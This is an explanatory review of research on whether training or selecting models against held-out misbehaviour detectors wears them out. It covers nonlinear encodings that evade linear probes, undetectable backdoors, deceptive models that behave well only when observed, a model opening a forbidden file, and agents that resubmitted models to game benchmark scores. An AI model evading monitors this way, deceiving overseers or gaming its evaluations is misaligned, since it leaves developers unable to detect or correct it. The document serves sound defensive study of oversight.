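The encryption example leaves out that the model itself must read the information to use it. If no reader could decode a concept's encoding, the later layers couldn't either, and the concept would have no effect on behaviour. A reader that can do everything the later layers do must be able to recover whatever they use.

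Fel and colleagues worked out what this decoding involves in the toy network that developed a nonlinear encoding under frequent refitting. Suppose a ReLU receives a + b, where a is a core feature and b the unwanted one. Its output is the sum of two parts:

ReLU(a + b) = ½(a + max(|a|, |b|)) + ½(b + m), where m = ab/max(|a|, |b|)

The first part is the same for b and −b, so only the second distinguishes them. A linear removal deletes b/2 and leaves m/2.

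| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | m/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The remaining term has the same sign as b when a is positive and the opposite sign when a is negative. If all four sign combinations are equally common, the term is uncorrelated with b, and a linear probe can't use it. A reader that also uses the sign of a recovers the sign of b every time.

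Their Lemma 1 states that a linear readout in the model has the same difficulty. Let h_odd be the part of the activation that changes sign with the unwanted feature x_u, and let δ be the prediction error, as before. Suppose the network fits the core features exactly and the removal has just taken place. The average error for a given input is then −β_u x_u, so for any fixed linear readout w,

E[δ w·h_odd] = −β_u w·E[x_u h_odd] = 0

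The last step holds because the removal leaves h_odd uncorrelated with x_u. The left-hand side measures how quickly the squared loss changes as the readout uses more of the nonlinear code. Since it is zero, a linear readout cannot reduce its loss by using the code, and the model needs a nonlinear decoder to use it.

The researchers confirmed this by removing the nonlinear block above the projection, so that a linear readout received the activation directly. With refitting every 10 steps, a small neural network could still read the feature with an R² of 0.93, but the model's accuracy fell to 0.50, which is chance. The fall was so large because each refit also removed part of the core features. In the five-seed version with the block in place, the small neural network that still read the feature well had the same shape as that block, so one nonlinear block was enough computation for both the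 model and the detector.

A language model also ends in a linear step, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token. If any of these scores is correlated with a yes-or-no concept, the average final activations with and without the concept must differ. By the theorem on equal averages, some linear probe on the final activations then beats guessing, though perhaps only slightly. The model may also represent the concept linearly again before the final layer, so developers can place probes at several later layers instead of decoding the concept where it is hidden.

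The same reasoning gives a test for whether a model has stopped using a concept. If a probe at least as strong as all the remaining layers combined can't detect the concept at a complete cut, those layers can't be using it either. Fel and colleagues apply this test at DINOv2's final layer, where their nonlinear probe has more capacity than the readout that follows. The test works only if the probe was trained successfully on enough examples.

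The reply is weaker in practice than it sounds, because the reader it guarantees is a copy of the model's later layers. Such a copy predicts what the model will do, which developers could learn by waiting for the output. They usually want to know why the model will do it, and finding the internal quantity that represents the reason still requires labels or some other way to interpret the computation. At an early layer, a reader as strong as the remaining layers is also nearly as large as the model. An activation oracle is closer to that size than any ordinary probe, but its size doesn't ensure that it has learned the right decoding.

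### What hiding costs the model

Training would be less likely to make a model hide a concept if hiding it made the model much worse at its task. How much worse depends on which detectors the model evades. A model can defeat a fixed linear probe without losing performance by moving the concept to a new direction, provided the later layers adjust to match. To defeat every linear probe at a layer and still use the concept, the model needs later layers that can recover it from a nonlinear encoding.

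In the toy network, that decoder reduced accuracy very little once training had produced it. Accuracy came within 0.01 of the best possible 0.792, compared with at most 0.608 without the unwanted feature. The main drawback was the extra training time, because the gradient towards either the code or its decoder starts near zero while the other is missing. This slow start protects short training runs more than long ones.

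It is less clear how much hiding computation would impair large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that linear probes work across diverse models and concepts, but lists counterexamples, such as features spread across several interacting parts of an activation. One early explanation for why linear probes work is that networks favour information that takes little computation to retrieve. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls this largely speculative.

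If the explanation is correct, a concept should be harder to hide the more places a model uses it. Either each place would need its own decoder, or one decoder would have to restore a linear copy for the others that a probe could read. The toy network had only one block above the projection and one output, so it can't show how quickly the difficulty grows.

### Behaviour that no efficient test can find

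A developer can copy a model's later layers without understanding what they compute, and cryptography shows how large the gap between copying and understanding can be. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under cryptographic assumptions that someone who controls the training of certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved that, for a class of deep networks, no test can reliably distinguish a tampered model from a clean one, however much computing power it uses.

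These results concern inspecting a model before anyone knows which input will cause the bad behaviour. A held-out detector usually has an easier task because it scores a particular response as the model produces it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment, studied this easier task in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024).

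They describe the task as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function f that outputs 0 or 1, then receives a randomly chosen input called the trigger. The attacker produces a second function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but can differ on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, including a complete description of the function, and must tell which case it is.

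| Class of functions | Defender's computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any class | Unlimited | Defence works if ε is small compared with 1/(VC dimension) |
| Classes that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples | Polynomial | Defence works if ε is small enough |
| Polynomial-size circuits | Polynomial | Defence does negligibly better than guessing, under cryptographic assumptions |
| Polynomial-size decision trees, with uniformly random inputs | About the time needed to run one tree | Defence works if ε is small enough |

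Time or size is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The VC dimension of a class of functions is the largest number of inputs to which the functions can assign every possible combination of outputs. For neural networks, it is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. The unlimited defender's chance of losing is proportional to the VC dimension times ε, the fraction of inputs on which the functions differ. If the VC dimension is one million and the functions differ on one input in a billion, that product is 0.001.

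The defender wins by training new functions on small samples of the suspect function's outputs, then taking a vote of their outputs on the input in question. The samples rarely include any of the few inputs where f and f* differ, so the vote usually gives f's original output. If the suspect function gives a different output, the defender rejects it. If an efficient learning algorithm exists, this strategy runs in polynomial time.

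The defence for decision trees needs no learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Each leaf at depth 30 receives about one in a billion random inputs, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in a million reaches that depth. A tree altered to change its answer on very few inputs must send the trigger to a deep leaf, unless the original tree already did, which is unlikely. The defender therefore only has to check the depth of the leaf that the input reaches.

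Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function reaches its answer, and activation detectors are meant to do something similar. The decision-tree result shows that examining the mechanism can take much less computation than learning the function. But the third row covers circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient detector of any design can work for every function that a network could compute.

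### Would ordinary training produce such a function?

The impossibility proof applies only when an attacker deliberately constructs the function. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but considers looser forms of obfuscation much more plausible, since people already struggle to understand most trained networks.

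The successful defences may also transfer poorly to deceptive models. The game assumes a random trigger, but a deceptive model would reason about when to misbehave. Training a new model from scratch could reproduce the deception, because the same kind of training caused it. ARC has more hope for mechanistic defences, which might recognise the computation a model uses to conclude that it is no longer in training, but it has few examples of them.

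Developers have an advantage over the defender in the game because they can observe the whole training process. In ARC's construction, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily win. Saved earlier versions of the model and the detector's scores during training might give developers comparable help. Evan Hubinger had a similar hope in 2022, when he proposed understanding each change that gradient descent makes.

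Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a reason to expect some hidden rules to stay learnable. If a model learned a rule for when to misbehave only from the labels on its training examples, a developer with as many labelled examples could use the same training procedure to learn that rule. Training on labels alone could not have installed a rule that was too hard to learn from examples.

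Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models followed an easily learned rule with 86% to 94% balanced accuracy on new inputs, and defenders with the same number of examples recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. For a hard rule, both the models and the defenders stayed at about 50%, although the models had memorised most of their training labels.

This result is encouraging about what training can install, but it doesn't provide a detector. The defender needs a representative sample of labelled cases, and Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply one. The proof also covers a rule chosen before training, not evasion that develops in response to a detector. Even a simple rule could have an obscure implementation that defeats a probe at a particular layer.

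### Misbehaviour that doesn't need the concept

The information-flow argument applies only to concepts that the behaviour depends on. A model can produce a harmful result without representing it as harmful or deceptive. A detector for harm or deception will then find nothing, because the representation is absent rather than hidden.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* makes this precise with a test for prime numbers. To test a number n, a program picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes for every a, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. A program that used this test to search for primes with some rare property might return a Carmichael number instead.

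The program contains the number 561, so in terms of mutual information it also contains the factors. But it never computes them or represents 561 as a false prime. A different calculation would expose the mistake. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 67, and dividing 67² by 561 leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560. The program doesn't do this calculation, so a detector would have to do it itself.

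ARC's main concern is an AI that predicts what cameras will show. It might predict smiling faces because people will be happy or because someone will tamper with the cameras, without ever determining which. ARC hopes that any two sufficiently different mechanisms can be distinguished efficiently, and it had no clear counterexample when the post was written. But the post's author saw only about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering.

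Language models could misbehave in a similar way. To open the forbidden file in the Countdown experiment, a model had to represent the file and the command that opens it, but it didn't have to represent opening the file as cheating. A model rewarded for pleasing answers could learn to state falsehoods that people like without checking whether they are true. A lie detector fitted to statements the model believes are false might not respond to these falsehoods.

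Training against a deception probe could encourage a model to mislead people without representing deception. Refitting the probe wouldn't help then, because the representation it detects would be gone. A text monitor that checks the facts might still work, because it doesn't rely on the model's representations.

The reply is more convincing for strategic deception. A model that behaves well when observed and badly otherwise must carry information that distinguishes the two situations. Developers might therefore do better to look for that information than for a general concept of deception, but they would still need examples of situations that the model treats as unobserved.

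### Which conclusion the reply defeats

People draw three conclusions from the case against held-out detectors, and the reply refutes only the strongest, that every possible detector fails. If the output carries information about a concept, some reader can recover that information at every complete cut, however training has changed the encoding. The cryptographic results don't contradict this, because they concern readers with limited computing power or tests that inspect a model without knowing which input matters. They do show that a suitable reader might be impossible to find or too slow to run.

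An entire family of detectors, such as all linear probes at one layer, could fail even if the reply is correct, because later layers can decode what those probes can't read. The reply is also no reason to doubt that held-out detectors get somewhat worse, since information can remain in a model while becoming harder for existing detectors to use.

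## How choosing models by a held-out detector wears it out

A held-out detector can influence a model even though its score never enters training. If developers discard every model the detector flags, change the training and try again, they will eventually keep a model that it doesn't flag. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* recommends a loop of this kind for early human-level AI systems, in which developers audit the model in several ways, look for the cause of any warning sign, return to an earlier stage and retrain. According to the essay, each loop applies a little selection pressure against the audits, so a model that passes only after many failures may be one that evades them.

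### Discarding models and training them to pass

In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott used a short calculation to argue that selecting models with a detector is very different from training on it. Suppose one in ten of a developer's training ideas produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, we would expect these results:

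| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Half of the 180 models that pass are aligned. A developer who picks ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes therefore raises the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to 50%.

Now suppose the developer trains every model until it passes. MacDermott assumes that a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to its parameters to pass the test. All 1,000 models then pass, but still only 100 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10%. He considers this result likely but not certain, because it is hard to predict how a penalty will change the course of training.

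He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. Asking strangers on the street works well, but announcing the sentence and a large prize in advance doesn't, because anyone can then look up the translation.

The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (aligned pass rate / misaligned pass rate)

In the example, multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 9 gives even odds. MacDermott accepts that selection helps much less if the detector is weak and alignment is rare. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that a model is aligned to about 2%. Current detectors may be closer to this case. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was unsure whether the assessment techniques available at the time of writing would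 be enough on their own to reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

### Repeated attempts

The 50% figure doesn't depend on how many models failed first if each idea works or fails independently of the others. Commenters doubted this assumption, since the same people usually come up with all the ideas and apply them to similar models. At the other extreme, where the ideas either all work or all fail, each failure is evidence that none of them work.

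| Failures before the first pass | Chance of alignment, independent ideas | Chance of alignment, ideas that work or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |

In the last column, one failure followed by one pass returns the developer to 10%, because the two results cancel out. A developer who reports only the final pass leaves out the earlier failure, which is the most important evidence.

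Developers also usually respond to a failure by revising the method that failed, using what the test found, rather than by picking a new idea at random. Suppose they revise each of the 820 failing models until it passes, and the 10 aligned ones stay aligned. Each of the 810 misaligned models either becomes aligned or stays misaligned but learns to pass. How many end up in each group depends on how often the revisions fix the cause of the failure.

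| Misaligned models that revision really fixes | Final models that are aligned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 75% | 71% |

If no revision fixes the cause, selection gives the same 10% as training the model until it passes, even though the detector's score was never part of the loss. Revising is better than starting again with a random idea only if revisions fix about half of the misaligned models. Here a person does the searching instead of gradient descent, but as in premise 2, the result depends on whether hiding the problem is easier than removing it.

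### Is there a sharp line between training and validation?

A reply to MacDermott argued that the two uses of a signal can't be cleanly separated. Ordinary training objectives already reward many things correlated with alignment, and there is no reason to treat the current mixture as the right starting point. Training on a test usually makes the test less informative, but it can also make aligned models more common, and the result depends on both effects.

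For example, suppose training on MacDermott's test made the test useless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer would do better to train on the test than to keep it for selection, which gives only 50%. The reply suggests this is most plausible early in training, if a model's values are still easy to change and it can't yet fake the test.

Selection is also expensive. In MacDermott's example, only 18% of models pass, so a developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does. A developer who can afford only three runs has a 45% chance of getting at least one passing model. The reply uses an example in which each run costs $10 billion, and recommends using good tests on trial runs to decide which ideas to drop before the main run.

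This weakens MacDermott's claim that training on a misalignment detector is doomed, but it is no reason to trust the detector afterwards. In the 60% example, the developer has a better model but no working test for misalignment.

### What reuse does to a test set

Test sets in machine learning have a related problem. A model's accuracy on examples kept out of training is a fair estimate of its accuracy on new examples until researchers use the results to decide what to try next.

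Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated examples with 10,000 random features and random yes-or-no labels, so no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data. They used 10,000 examples for training and held out another 10,000. They kept a feature only if its correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. A classifier that combined 500 of these features was right on over 63% of the held-out examples.

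The researchers used the held-out examples only to reject features, but the features that remained were the ones that happened to fit those examples. Their chance correlation with the label averages about 0.015. Together, 500 of them produce a signal of about 7.6 against noise of 22.4 (the square root of 500), which is enough to predict the label correctly 63% of the time.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which limits what researchers learn from each check. If the training and held-out results agree to within a threshold, the researchers see only the training result. If they disagree, the researchers see the held-out result with random noise added, and this uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Leaving out constants and a slowly growing factor, the number of held-out examples this requires is

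n ≈ √B × log(m/β) / τ²

where m is the number of checks, B is the budget of disagreements, τ is the largest acceptable error and β is the chance that the guarantee fails. Checks that confirm the training result cost very little, since doubling n roughly squares the number allowed. Disagreements cost more, and allowing four times as many takes twice as many examples.

They also analysed a version that returns only a yes-or-no verdict, which is closer to how developers would use a misbehaviour detector. Ten verdicts can come out in at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so the chance that the next choice happens to suit the held-out examples is at most 1,024 times what it would be for a choice fixed in advance. By the standard bound for averages, estimating a rate to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 examples without reuse and 2,450 after ten verdicts.

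Years of reuse damaged the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, less than the random-data experiment might suggest. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new test images, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. But each percentage point gained on the old test set came with about 1.1 on the new one, whereas the newest models should have gained little on the new images if researchers had been tuning their models to the old ones. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

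Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. When they chose the images that human annotators had matched to their labels most consistently, the models scored about 2 points higher than on the original test set. They could not rule out that reusing the original test set had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. They suggested that they saw no overfitting because researchers may have learned little about the test set from each result, or because standard training may produce models so similar that choosing among them causes little overfitting.

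### From test sets to detectors of misbehaviour

Both results concern test sets whose labels are correct, or nearly so. Dwork and colleagues studied the risk that a limited sample is unrepresentative, which a larger sample reduces. But a misaligned model that evades a probe may also evade it on a million new prompts. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee would give developers an accurate estimate of how often the probe flags the model, which can be very different from how often the model misbehaves.

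The ImageNet result is also only partly reassuring, because a detector's verdict can depend on how a model represents its own misbehaviour, whereas a photograph's label doesn't depend on the model that classifies it. The similarity of models might still help. If ordinary training produces models that all misbehave in ways the detector can recognise, developers will have few evasive models to select by accident.

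Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce a failure such as deception in small language models. The agents used scores on misbehaviour benchmarks to choose what to try next, but couldn't see the test examples or train on them, so the scores influenced the models only through selection.

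In one experiment, the agents selected methods by their scores on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. The best method closed 71% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On two benchmarks the agents hadn't used, it closed 2% of the gap in one case and widened it by 12% in the other. The same thing happened with three benchmarks for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference, on average, to scores on the others.

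Selecting on three to five benchmarks at once worked much better. For all ten failures Chen and colleagues studied, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never used. A method is therefore less likely to pass several different checks by accident than to pass just one.

Even then, the highest scores overstated how much the methods had improved. Chen and colleagues tested methods from different parts of the rankings with Petri, an automated testing tool that gives safer models lower scores. For deception, the Petri score was 8.1 near the bottom of the ranking, 5.4 in the middle and 5.7 at the top. On ImageNet, by contrast, higher scores kept bringing real gains. But the comparison covered only four methods for each of two failures, and the small models may have had little room left to improve.

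Chen and colleagues note that luck also biases each winner's score upwards, because the winner was the best of roughly 150 methods. If all 150 were equally good and each score had a random error of 2 points, the highest would be about 5 points too high on average. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a higher score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 methods that the researchers confirmed as cheating.

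These benchmarks measure what models write, so the experiments don't show how quickly selection would wear out a probe. The agents were also trying to raise the scores, and they tested far more methods than a developer could practically test with full training runs.

### Can developers tell a repair from a broken detector?

Some researchers expect developers to respond to a failed detector by building a better one, or by finding ways to train against detectors without defeating them. In an online exchange, a critic objected that developers mostly won't know whether they have made progress or "just trained away your signal". He considered this inability to iterate the central difficulty of alignment, though he thought some forms of iteration were possible, but only if developers constantly suspected they were fooling themselves. The other participant agreed that iteration would be tricky and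 mainly disputed how many people consider it the core problem.

The critic is right that developers can't tell from the original detector's score whether a revision fixed the model, so they need other evidence. Anthropic proposes looking for the cause before changing anything, by reading training logs and data or by testing versions saved during the run. If the cause is a reward function that rewards cheating, correcting it is more likely to remove the misbehaviour than trying variations until the detector stops flagging the model. In the earlier calculation, this would raise the share of misaligned models that revision actually fixes.

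Anthropic also suggests having researchers who know all the checks try to build a deliberately misaligned model that passes them. If the researchers succeed, the checks need work, but their failure would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

How many times a developer can safely repeat the loop depends on the number and variety of checks. *Putting up Bumpers* suggests that thousands of repetitions might do little harm with excellent versions of every check it lists, while a handful could be too many with only two or three checks. These figures are judged rather than measured, and the essay adds that any estimate also depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with.

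### When to check

A developer who uses a held-out detector only once, at the end of training, learns the least from it and so has the fewest chances to tune the model to it. But by then the developer has paid for the whole run, and a capable model may be better at passing the test than it was earlier. The detector may also have gradually become unreliable during the run, which a few earlier checks could have revealed.

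Checking during training can also prevent harm. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that stopping fine-tuning early could avoid it while preserving performance on the task. In some cases, fine-tuning had to stop when the model had made only 75% to 87% of its progress on the task. If the model had been checked only at the end, the aligned version would already have been lost unless someone had saved it.

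Keeping whichever saved version passes the test makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment. Suppose a run is either aligned or misaligned throughout, with the pass rates from MacDermott's example, and the test's mistakes on different versions are independent. If a misaligned run has ten saved versions, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. Choosing a passing version from ten therefore lowers the chance that it is aligned to 15%, from 50% when only one version is tested and passes. If the developer instead tests two versions and abandons the run unless both pass, the chance rises to 90%. Both effects would be smaller in practice because one detector will often make the same mistake on neighbouring versions.

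*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes checks at three stages: on the model's behaviour during training, on the final version before release, and during deployment, when the model meets situations that training didn't cover. Developers could use different detectors at each stage, so that the ones guiding decisions during training aren't also the final test. Chen and colleagues similarly used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then used Petri, which had played no part in that choice, for the final test.

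That arrangement protects the final test only while the model passes. If the model fails, the developer will probably change the training in response, and the next model will no longer be independent of that test.
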